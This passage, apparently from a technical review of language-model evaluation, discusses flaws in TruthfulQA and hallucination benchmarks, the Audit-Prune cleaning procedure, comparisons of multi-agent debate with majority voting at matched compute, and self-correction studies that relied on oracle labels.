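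The filter used one prompt, which puts that prompt at a disadvantage. Another prompt for GPT-3 could look better on the 437 questions simply because Lin and colleagues didn't use it in the filter. Current models are too different from GPT-3 for this to matter much.

Most papers report one of four scores:

| Score | What it counts | Result of answering "No comment" every time |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Answers that assert nothing false | 100% |
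| Truthful and informative | Truthful answers that also address the question | 0% |
| MC1 | Questions where the one true option gets the highest probability | Not possible |
| MC2 | Share of probability that goes to true options | Not possible |

The last two are multiple-choice scores. For MC2, a script computes the probability $p(a)$ that the model assigns to each reference answer, and then

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p(a)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p(a) + \sum_{a \in \text{false}} p(a)},$$

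averaged over all questions.

Abstaining on TruthfulQA counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so papers that report only the truthful score don't show whether a model is better informed or just evasive. The best GPT-3 set-up was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so 37% of its answers were truthful but uninformative. The human who took the test scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

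### Repeating misconceptions and inventing facts

TruthfulQA targets what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, which are false statements a model learned because people often write them, such as GPT-3's claim that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis. They contrast this with GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123, which is actually 152,643. GPT-3 produced that plausible-looking number because it had failed to learn multiplication, not because it had learned the wrong answer from human writing.

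Invented facts, such as a false birth date for an obscure politician or a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, are closer to the multiplication error. The model has too little information and makes up the rest. A method may well help with one kind of falsehood and not the other. A prompt that tells the model to distrust popular beliefs should improve its TruthfulQA score but not stop it from inventing citations, since those don't come from popular beliefs. A detector that samples several answers and checks whether they agree can catch an invented date, because the date tends to change from one sample to the next, but it can miss a misconception, because the model may repeat it every time.

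Scores on the two benchmarks also changed differently with model size. In 2021, larger models were less truthful on TruthfulQA than smaller ones from the same family. The larger models did better on Lin and colleagues' control questions, which had the same sentence structure but didn't touch on a misconception. Testing a new method on such control questions would help show whether it corrects misconceptions or improves factual answers in general.

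By early 2025, this pattern had changed, and the highest scorers were often the most capable models overall. TruthfulQA's creators accepted that a score depends on both background knowledge and a disposition to tell the truth. They noted that if every developer trained that disposition well, most of the remaining differences between models would come from knowledge. A rise in a current model's score could therefore mean that it recalls more.

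### Picking the answer without the question

The multiple-choice version has a flaw that the free-answer version avoids, which is that the options can give away the answer. Turner and Kurzeja demonstrated this in January 2025 on 256 MC1 questions. They used two rules that any student would recognise:

- Rule out an option if it implies another option. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and its options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Only one option can be right, so it's neither of these.
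- Pick the odd one out. When asked what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake, most options have you drowning, dying or falling in love, and one says that nothing happens.

Their decision tree applies both rules, keeps the result with fewer options left and guesses among those. It never uses the question, yet its expected score was 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 80.8% for the best model at the time. The 79.6% assumes that people apply the rules by hand. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied them, the tree scored 66.6%. The 79.6% may also be slightly too high, because the first rule, as they originally applied it, contained a logical error.

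The TruthfulQA team responded by releasing a version with two options, one true and one false. They picked the false one by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true one in length and format. They also argued that older results were probably still valid. In the original MC1 procedure, the model never sees the options together, so it can't look for the odd one out, although many later users did show all the options at once. Models' scores on the old and new versions were also closely related.

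Their other argument is weaker. Nearly all models scored higher with two options than with several, and the authors took this as a sign that the extra options had not provided useful clues. But random guessing scores 50% with two options and about 22% with the original ones, so scores should rise anyway.

The two-option version of TruthfulQA also contains clues to the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used a benchmark's own training set if it had one and otherwise half of the test set. The model reached 83% accuracy on two-option TruthfulQA.

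Some of that is luck, since a classifier also gets credit for correct guesses. If it either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share of questions it knows is $(A - c)/(1 - c)$, where $A$ is its accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of guessing:

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Options only (%) | Share known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
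| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

MMLU-Pro does worse than MMLU, although its extra answer options were meant to make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of these options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by a language model are easier to tell apart from the correct answer.

These numbers don't prove that models use the clues in an ordinary test. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Some of the 83% on TruthfulQA comes from real knowledge, because many of its answers restate the question. A model that sees the options "Water cannot be turned into wine" and "Jesus turned water into wine" hardly needs the question, and it can pick the first because it knows it is true.

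### Six features of wording

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) by using a classifier with no factual knowledge. It uses six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and how varied the vocabulary is. A logistic regression turned these into a score for every answer in the 790 pairs of the two-option version. On questions it hadn't trained on, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly.

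The main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.715. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means that the features are useless. Most of the signal came from the two negation features, and without them the AUC fell to 0.592.

The problem is much worse in HaluEval, a widely used benchmark for hallucination detectors. In its question-answering part, a detector must classify a given answer as correct or hallucinated. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the six features reach an AUC of 0.973. A rule that labels every answer over 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. A new detector that beats an older one on this data may just be more sensitive to length. HaluBench, a newer benchmark, has the same flaw because 10,000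 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval. The six features also do well on MedHallu, a medical benchmark, with an AUC of 0.821.

Clues in the wording of TruthfulQA's answers are most misleading when a method learns from the benchmark. Lin and colleagues intended it for models that had seen none of its questions, but some steering methods use its true and false answers to find a "truth" direction in the activations. If true answers contain more negations, the method may find a negation direction instead.

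Namjoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on nine models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer, hedged and full of negations, and the true one was a plain positive statement. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B got only 26.7% right, far below chance, compared with 63.4% on another 131 pairs with natural wording. It had learned something about truth, but an answer's style could easily override it.

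### How the audit removes leaking pairs

Namjoo and colleagues also built a procedure, Audit-Prune, that deletes the pairs responsible for most of the leak:

1. Compute the six features for both answers in every pair, and fit the logistic regression. This gives a weight $\beta_f$ for each feature $f$.
2. For each feature, find the average difference between true and false answers over the whole dataset, $\bar{\Delta}_f$, and the difference within each pair $i$, $\Delta_{i,f}$, both in standard deviations.
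3. Give each pair the score

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\;\mathbb{1}[\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar{\Delta}_f > 0].$$

4. Delete the pair with the highest score, refit everything, and repeat until the AUC is at or below 0.53.
5. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above 0.53.

Because of the indicator in the third step, a pair scores only on features that differ in the usual direction. For example, true answers usually contain more negations. If a pair's true answer has two more than its false one, the pair scores high and is likely to be removed. If the false answer has more, the pair scores zero for that feature, and keeping it helps offset the pattern in other pairs. Refitting is essential, because when the researchers ranked the pairs only once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.58.

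The result, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 60% of the pairs and has an AUC of 0.528. It ranks 14 open models much as the full set does (rank correlation 0.915), though random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961. Training on it raised the Llama classifier's accuracy on the reversed pairs from 26.7% to 45.0%, and five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. The Llama classifier's accuracy was still below chance, so the cleaning did not remove the bias completely.

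The AUC of 0.528 is somewhat optimistic, because the procedure deletes and restores pairs until this same AUC, computed from the same six features, is low enough. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with other features could still find clues. Someone should run Chandak and colleagues' options-only model on the cleaned set before anyone treats it as repaired.

### When "no" is the right answer

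A defender of TruthfulQA could object that negation is part of its subject, because the benchmark asks about false beliefs and the natural way to correct a false belief is to deny it. Namjoo and colleagues make this point themselves and advise caution in interpreting the role of negation. If Audit-Prune deletes a pair because the right answer is "No, water cannot be turned into wine", it removes a good question about a misconception.

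The objection is valid for individual questions, but the total score can still be misleading. A method that only makes the model more inclined to contradict would score higher on TruthfulQA, but the model would then wrongly deny true claims that sound unlikely. Deleting pairs is one remedy. Adding questions about surprising truths, where the sceptical answer is wrong, would be better because it would keep the misconceptions and penalise a model that denies everything. This takes more work, since someone has to write and check the new questions.

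### Free answers and newer benchmarks

Removing the options gets rid of clues in the options altogether. In answer matching, the model under test sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then decides whether this answer means the same as the reference. Chandak and colleagues compared this with other ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest MATH problems, where a program can check the free answers exactly. Agreement with that check, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was:

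| Scoring method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Pick the option with the highest probability, without showing the options | 0.07 |
| Show all the options and let the model choose | 0.26 |
| Ask about each option separately, true or false | 0.43 |
| Let a large model (DeepSeek V3) judge the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Let a 1.7-billion-parameter model match the answer to the reference | 0.97 |

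MC1 uses the method with the lowest agreement. Maths probably makes that method look worse than it would on TruthfulQA, because the model can't write out its working. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but it often counted different questions as correct. A paper that relied on it could report a plausible average and still be wrong about which problems its proposed method fixed.

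On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, small models that checked free-form answers against a reference answer agreed with human graders nearly as well as the humans agreed with one another. Removing the answer options also left more room for models to improve. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model tested in 2025 scored 60%. The evaluation did not cost more, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

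Answer matching works only if a question has a single right answer and makes sense without its options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions for this reason, and the remaining ones were skewed towards STEM. They did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or a list of several answers, which a method that encourages hedging might produce by accident. Even without options, MMLU would still mostly test knowledge.

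For factual recall, SimpleQA Verified is a better choice than TruthfulQA. It has 1,000 corrected questions with short answers, and 90% of them ask for a single fact. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% on it with thinking off. That left a lot of room for improvement, though newer models probably leave less. Their other dataset, EntityQuestions, generates its questions from templates, so a question is hard only when the fact is obscure.

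Other benchmarks cover failures that MMLU and TruthfulQA don't test. FACTS first tested whether a long answer stays within a document supplied in the prompt, and later added parts on recall and web search. HalluLens includes questions about things that don't exist, where the model should detect that it has nothing to recall. AA-Omniscience uses short questions from professional fields and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

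| Claim about a method | Suitable test | What a gain would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats fewer misconceptions | TruthfulQA with free answers, scored as truthful and informative | Whether it invents fewer facts |
| It recalls more facts | SimpleQA Verified or EntityQuestions | Whether any additional tokens would have helped as much |
| It stays within its source | The document part of FACTS | Whether it is more accurate without a source |
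| It invents less about unfamiliar things | HalluLens | Whether it also refuses questions it could answer |
| It solves problems in several steps | MATH, if the model hasn't saturated it | Whether it reasons better outside maths |

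## Comparing methods at equal compute

A debate among three copies of a model over two rounds takes six model calls, while a greedy pass takes one. If the debate scores higher, the copies may have corrected one another, or six attempts may be better than one. The usual remedy is to sample the baseline as many times as the method calls the model and take a vote among the answers.

### Why a vote beats a single answer

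Suppose a model answers a question several times, each answer is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and all the wrong answers are the same. A vote of three is right if at least two of the answers are right:

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The same calculation for other cases gives, in per cent:

| One answer | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|
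| 80 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| 60 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
| 40 | 35.2 | 31.7 |
| 20 | 10.4 | 5.8 |

Voting over a model's sampled answers helps on questions it gets right more than 50% of the time and hurts on those below that threshold, assuming its wrong answers are all the same. The threshold is lower if the wrong answers vary.

A benchmark contains some questions that the model usually gets right and some that it usually gets wrong. If it has 70 questions that the model gets right 80% of the time and 30 that it gets right 20% of the time, the average score is 62% with one answer per question, 65.8% with a majority vote over three answers and 67.7% with a vote over five. With more samples, the average score approaches 70% but never exceeds it, because the vote becomes almost always right on the 70 questions and almost always wrong on the other 30. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) use a model of this kind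 in *Reasoning in Token Economies* to explain why self-consistency scores rise smoothly and then level off.

Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same questions, which weakens the vote. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models this with a correlation $\rho$, where all the copies succeed or fail together with probability $\rho$ and are otherwise independent. If each copy is right with probability $p = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a vote of three is right only 62.4% of the time. Debate tends to make the answers still more alike, because each copy reads what the others wrote. It therefore has to correct enough mistakes to make up for the lost diversity.

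### What counts as the same budget

Researchers have matched methods on at least five budgets, and each leaves something out:

| Budget | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Requests to the model | How much the model reads and writes in each |
| Tokens | All text read and written | That reading is usually cheaper than writing |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by their prices | Anything the provider doesn't charge for |
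| Latency | Time until the final answer | How much hardware ran in parallel |
| Thinking tokens | Reasoning written before an answer | Prompts, including other agents' messages |

The choice of how to count tokens matters most for debate, where much of the compute goes to reading input. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B for three rounds on hard versions of the GSM8K problems. The copies either debated or each revised its own answer without seeing the others, and both conditions ended with a vote. Debate used 15,812 input tokens and 2,428 output tokens per problem, compared with 3,060 and 2,336 for the isolated copies. Debate therefore used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, but it would be only about 2.1 times as expensive if an output token cost four times as much as an input token.

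Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for how many independent samples use as many tokens as one debate. (PACE stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation.) Let $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and let each agent after the first round read the others' latest messages. If a sample has a prompt of $c$ tokens and an answer of $\ell$ tokens, the equivalent number of samples is

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

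With three agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, $k = 6 + 6 \times 0.5 = 9$, where the first term is the number of calls and the second is the extra reading. To check this, suppose the prompt and the answer are 300 tokens each. Six calls use 3,600 tokens. In round two, each of the three agents also reads two 300-token messages, which adds 1,800 tokens. The total is 5,400 tokens, the same as nine samples of 600 tokens.

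A vote over three samples is thus a weak baseline for a debate of this size, which is the size Du and colleagues mainly used. Compute grows quickly with the size of the debate. Five agents and three rounds use as much compute as 35 samples at the same $r$, or 52.5 if every agent rereads all the messages from all earlier rounds.

A debate and its baseline don't need exactly equal compute. Showing that debate adds something requires a baseline with at least as much compute as the debate. A vote with less compute is enough to show that debate adds nothing over voting, provided it scores at least as well. The debate's first-round answers can be used for this vote, so no further generation is needed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this to results that Choi, Zhu and Li published in 2025 for 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. A single answer averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a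 vote over the five agents' first-round answers 74.7%. The debate scored 4.5 points above a single answer but 3.2 points below the vote, which used less compute.

### What happened when researchers matched the budgets

Wang and colleagues compared seven strategies on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time, and measured how many calls and tokens and how much money each used. They allowed about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency took 20 samples, one per call. Debate used 18 calls, for six agents over three rounds. Reflexion, in which a model critiques its failed attempt and tries again, used 19.

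Self-consistency generally did best on four of the five main datasets, and on the fifth, HotpotQA, it did about as well as debate and Reflexion. Prompts that tell the model to make a plan or to split the question into parts also mostly lost to a plain vote. (Planning combined with a vote did win on HotpotQA.)

In the debate curves, debate and voting score the same for the first six calls because they are the same procedure up to that point. After that, the voters keep drawing new answers while the debaters read the old ones, and debate improves more slowly than voting. Answers within a debate also became less varied from round to round.

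A year later, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five published debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. They adjusted the methods to about six calls per question. Some of the GPT-4o-mini results, in per cent:

| Procedure | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
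| Chain of thought | 80.7 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 95.7 | 74.0 | – |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 68.1 |
| AgentVerse, a debate method with a judge | 80.4 | 92.7 | 64.5 | 85.6 |

The paper reports that the debate methods beat direct answers in 34 of 45 comparisons with this model, although its results table shows 32 wins and a tie. The same table shows only five wins against chain of thought. The count fell because asking the model to think step by step, which takes one call, improved the baseline. No debate method was significantly better than chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of four models and nine benchmarks.

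In places, the text is more negative than the data support. It says that Du and colleagues' method did worse than chain of thought on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but the method scored higher on GSM8K and MATH and tied on MMLU-Pro. On MATH it also beat self-consistency. Self-consistency had the highest score on five of the seven benchmarks where a vote was possible, so it is the better default.

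These models wrote fairly short answers. Newer reasoning models can think for thousands of tokens within one call, so the alternative to several agents may be a single agent that thinks for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this in April 2026 with two open models and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two datasets where the model has to connect several facts. One agent got the whole budget of thinking tokens, while five multi-agent designs had to divide the same budget among their agents. Average accuracy, in per cent:

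| Thinking budget (tokens) | One agent | Sequential agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and a different agent carries out each one. This design does worse than a single agent, and the gap is more than noise. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a 1,000-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only as a single agent and 72 only in the sequential design. A paired test gives $z = 52/\sqrt{196} = 3.7$. For Qwen3-30B, the counts were 96 and 60, which gives $z = 2.9$. The evidence against debate is much weaker, because debate trailed the single agent by only 0.6 points with 10,000 tokens.

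The multi-agent lead at 100 tokens is doubtful. More than four fifths of the sequential design's advantage there comes from the two Gemini models, and Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's token limits did not reliably control its thinking.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument. If agents pass on messages $M$ that they wrote from a context $C$, the messages can't contain more information about the answer $Y$ than the context did:

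$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

This guarantees a win for the single agent only if it makes full use of $C$. Real models overlook things, so another agent's summary may still help. The sequential design did better than the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, but the single agent stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences.

### The PACE audit

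In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined results from nine studies, including those of Zhang and colleagues and of Tran and Kiela. Five of the studies compared the same multi-agent systems with both a greedy pass and a baseline that draws several samples. The multi-agent system beat the greedy pass in 123 of the 318 such pairs of comparisons, but 53 of those gains disappeared against the sampled baseline.

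By the audit's estimate, only 15 of these 53 gains were large enough to distinguish from chance even against a greedy pass, so the count doesn't show that extra compute caused 53 real improvements. The other 70 gains remained after the change of baseline, though some of those baselines may still have used fewer tokens than the systems they were compared with.

Across the eight studies with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the baselines. They were significantly ahead in 35 of 474 comparisons and significantly behind in 171. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 points where the researchers had enforced a shared budget. The shared-budget figure rests on two studies, which also used different tasks and models, so the smaller deficit does not show that tighter matching helps debate.

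The audit has serious limits, most of which the paper states:

- It is not a systematic review. The author chose the first five studies without a search protocol, and six of the nine are sceptical audits of multi-agent systems.
- One paper, by Zhang and colleagues, supplies 180 of the 516 system configurations. Many comparisons also share a baseline, so they are not independent.
- All eight study averages are negative, but Tran and Kiela's becomes slightly positive without their sequential design, which could arguably count as a single agent.
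- Nobody checked the whole extraction by hand.

The audit's statistical model predicts that the new system in the next study will score between about 13 points below and 3 points above a baseline that scores 60%. This prediction is a good reason to demand a sampled baseline, but the range is too wide to show that a particular new system doesn't work.

The paper also reports a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five copies debated for three rounds, using about as many tokens as 22 samples. They scored 56.7%, compared with an estimated 58.1% for voting with the same number of tokens. The 95% interval for the difference (debate's score minus voting's) runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so debate could have a modest advantage. After debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.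 Agreement after a debate is therefore a much weaker sign that the answer is right than agreement among independent samples.

Other studies from 2026 mostly agree:

- Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU. Against a vote of nine samples, neither gain remained. Nine samples match the debate in calls but use fewer tokens, so this comparison was generous to debate.
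- Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, matched token budgets at 980 combinations of settings. Voting did at least as well in 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the budget was loose, since reading then took up a smaller share of it.
- Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six programs that design a multi-agent system automatically. A vote of five usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

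### Whether the messages help

Debate can correct mistakes and still be a poor use of tokens. In each round, some agents fix a wrong answer and others abandon a right one. If a share $q$ of the wrong answers gets fixed and a share $v$ of the right ones gets lost, average accuracy changes from $p$ to

$$p' = p(1-v) + (1-p)q$$

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy moves towards $q/(q+v)$ if these shares stay constant. An agent that starts above this level loses accuracy with every round.

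Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both shares on their hard arithmetic problems. Qwen's agents fixed 18.8% of wrong answers and lost 6.9% of right ones, so their accuracy should move towards 73%. Ministral-3-8B's agents fixed 10.7% and lost 70.0%, so theirs should move towards 13%. Qwen's measured accuracy rose from 25.6% for a single pass to 58.8% after debate, while Ministral's fell from 24.7% to 20.7%. The formula describes the average agent rather than the final vote, but it correctly predicts the direction of both changes.

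Qwen's rise came from revising and voting rather than from debate. In the controls, isolated copies that only revised their own answers reached 61.0%, and copies that read solutions to unrelated problems reached 63.2%. Relevant messages helped no more than irrelevant ones. However, the researchers cut each message to 140 tokens, which may have removed the steps that a reader needed to find a mistake.

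### Where the more elaborate method wins

Wang and colleagues found a clear exception in the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They tested Tree-of-Thoughts, a search method in which the model proposes partial solutions, rates them and continues with the best. With GPT-4, it beat the other strategies by a wide margin at equal budgets, because the other strategies' scores levelled off early. With GPT-3.5, it lost to a vote among sampled answers, so the search seems to need a model that can propose and judge steps well enough.

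The exception makes sense because a vote will usually discard a right answer that the model rarely finds, while a search can drop bad beginnings early. A vote is also an unusually weak baseline for this puzzle, since a program could check whether each of 100 sampled expressions uses the four numbers and equals 24, and return any that does. Comparing the search with that program would show more clearly what the search adds.

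On ordinary benchmarks, two results favour systems in which agents read one another's work. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and compared methods at equal estimated running time. Voting scored at best 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer, a further layer of copies reads all the answers and writes new ones, and a last copy produces the final answer.

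Debate's 13-question lead would be significant on the paired test only if the two methods differed in correctness on at most 43 of the 1,000 questions, which is unlikely at 70% accuracy. The mixture's 27-question lead would be significant with up to 189 such differences, which is plausible. But these are the best of several configurations tried on the same questions, so luck probably played some part in which ones came out best. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a two-layer mixture 7.2 points worse than voting on the same benchmark, though with a much smaller model. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a small average advantage for debate with open models, made up of many wins and losses that nearly cancel.

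Debate between different models is more promising, since they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues let each agent pick a model at random from a mixed set, and all the debate methods they tried this on improved. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of one model. However, a mixed debate has two advantages over a single model: the mix of models and the debate itself. Separating their effects requires a baseline that takes a vote over the same mixture.

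Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, ran that baseline. They argue that debate often fails because the prompt tells agents either to win, which leads them to mislead the judge, or to agree, which leads them to give up correct objections. They instead prompt two different models to supply missing evidence and concede good points, and then a judge decides. The main task was to say whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake.

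When GPT-4o-mini debated with Llama 3.1 70B, the pair scored 2.6 points higher than the better of the two models alone, averaged over ten runs. Debate also beat self-consistency at about 14,700 tokens per question, and a two-model vote even when the vote used 28 calls. This is the best evidence here that exchanging messages can improve results at equal compute. But with the weaker Mistral Small as its partner, GPT-4o-mini did 1.5 points worse than on its own. There was also no gain on GSM8K.

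The measure deserves some suspicion too. It is the F2 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake) with recall $R$ (the share of mistakes found):

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

The score weights recall much more heavily than precision, so a detector that flags every response can score well. If 60% of the responses contained mistakes, that detector would score 88.2%, which is higher than the protocol's average of 83.5%. On the maths task, one set of published scores implies a recall of 100% and a precision of only 64%. The protocol may be better at judging responses, or it may just flag more of them. A baseline that always says "mistake" would take no compute and would help determine which is true.

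### When each agent has different evidence

If every agent gets the same prompt, a debate can only help the agents use the information they already have, and extra samples or longer thinking can do that too. If each agent holds different evidence, agents that vote separately may all be wrong, so they need to communicate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting on a puzzle in which five agents share clues that point to a wrong candidate, while the private clues divided among them point to the right one. Debate scored 18.2%. A vote over about 30 samples, each given one agent's clues, scored 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. Both scored below the 25% expected from picking one of the four candidates at random, and a debate with messages from other puzzles scored 24.8%. The agents rarely shared all their private clues. A single pass with all the clues in one prompt scored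 92.5% and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth as many as the debate.

The vote was a fair control for the claim that communication helps, but the single pass is the comparison that matters to a user. Splitting the evidence among agents makes sense only if it doesn't fit into one prompt or the agents aren't allowed to share all of it.

Jwalapuram and colleagues built a finance task with long price tables and designed a system for it by hand, in which some agents look up prices and others calculate. With most of the models, this system balanced accuracy and cost better than voting or the automatically designed systems did. But ordinary code coordinated the agents and made the final comparison, so part of the advantage may come from the code.

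They also report large gains for some automatic systems on the maths questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, they compared these systems with a vote over only five samples, which used far less compute. The gains may be real, but a comparison with a vote using the same compute is needed to show that they come from the systems' design.

### What is hard to match

Hidden reasoning is the biggest obstacle to comparing methods at equal compute on closed models. A user can set a limit on thinking tokens but often can't see how many the model used or what it wrote. Tran and Kiela found that the visible thoughts of a single Gemini call stopped well short of the limit, while several calls under the same total limit produced more text. In their error analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential agents wrote about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent,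 although both had a nominal limit of 1,000.

This imbalance weakens the results in which a multi-agent design beat a single Gemini agent, because extra reasoning may explain the win. It doesn't weaken the finding that one agent did better, since that agent used less compute. Researchers can at least report the limits, the number of calls and the total cost, and test the same idea on an open model where they can count every token.

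Methods that use the same number of tokens may still differ in waiting time and design effort. Nine samples for a vote can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. A two-round debate has to finish its opening answers before any replies can start, so it can take longer than voting even when both use the same number of tokens. Results tables also rarely include the effort of designing a system. Someone who tries 20 arrangements of agents and publishes the best has used compute on all 20.

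Counting matching answers doesn't work for tasks like writing essays or programs, because two outputs are almost never identical. That is why Zhang and colleagues have no self-consistency scores for programming, and why AgentVerse compares its 85.6% on HumanEval only with single-call baselines. For such tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests drawing several independent samples and adding one call that reads them all and writes the final version. If a debate can't beat this at equal tokens, its further rounds add nothing. Another option, which takes less compute, is to return the sample that most resembles the others.

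When the task is writing programs, tests can replace the vote, but both the method and the baseline need access to them. A method that runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again should be compared with a baseline that writes the same number of programs independently and keeps one that passes.

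## Baselines given worse prompts, settings or information

A baseline can use the same model, questions and token budget as the method and still be unfair. Its prompt may leave out part of the task, a low output limit may cut off its answers, or the scoring script may fail to find them. Researchers may have tried many prompts for their own method and only one for the baseline. The method may also use information that the baseline doesn't get, such as the correct answers. These faults are easy to miss in a results table because the baseline's score can still look plausible.

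### Self-correction with the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined four published methods in which models revise their answers and found three faults in the original evaluations.

Two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, relied on oracle labels, meaning correct answers that a real user wouldn't have. In these methods, a script compares each answer with the reference and stops the revision as soon as one is right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of this with the labels and then without them. The results for GPT-3.5, in per cent:

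| Benchmark | First answer | After revision, with labels | After two rounds, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge, multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |

With labels, the model revises only wrong answers, so accuracy can't fall. If it fixes a share $q$ of them, accuracy goes from $p$ to $p + (1-p)q$. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 fixed 35% of its wrong answers this way. Without labels, it had to choose which answers to change, and it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

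On multiple-choice questions, the labels also let a model succeed by elimination. CommonSenseQA has five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random after each wrong answer, without repeating a rejected option, two guesses among the remaining four would have fixed half of the 24.2% it got wrong, on average. That would have raised its score to 87.9%. The reported 89.7% is only 1.8 points higher, so most of the gain requires no self-correction. A fair baseline for the oracle version would be a model that draws up to two fresh answers and uses the same labels to stop at the right one.

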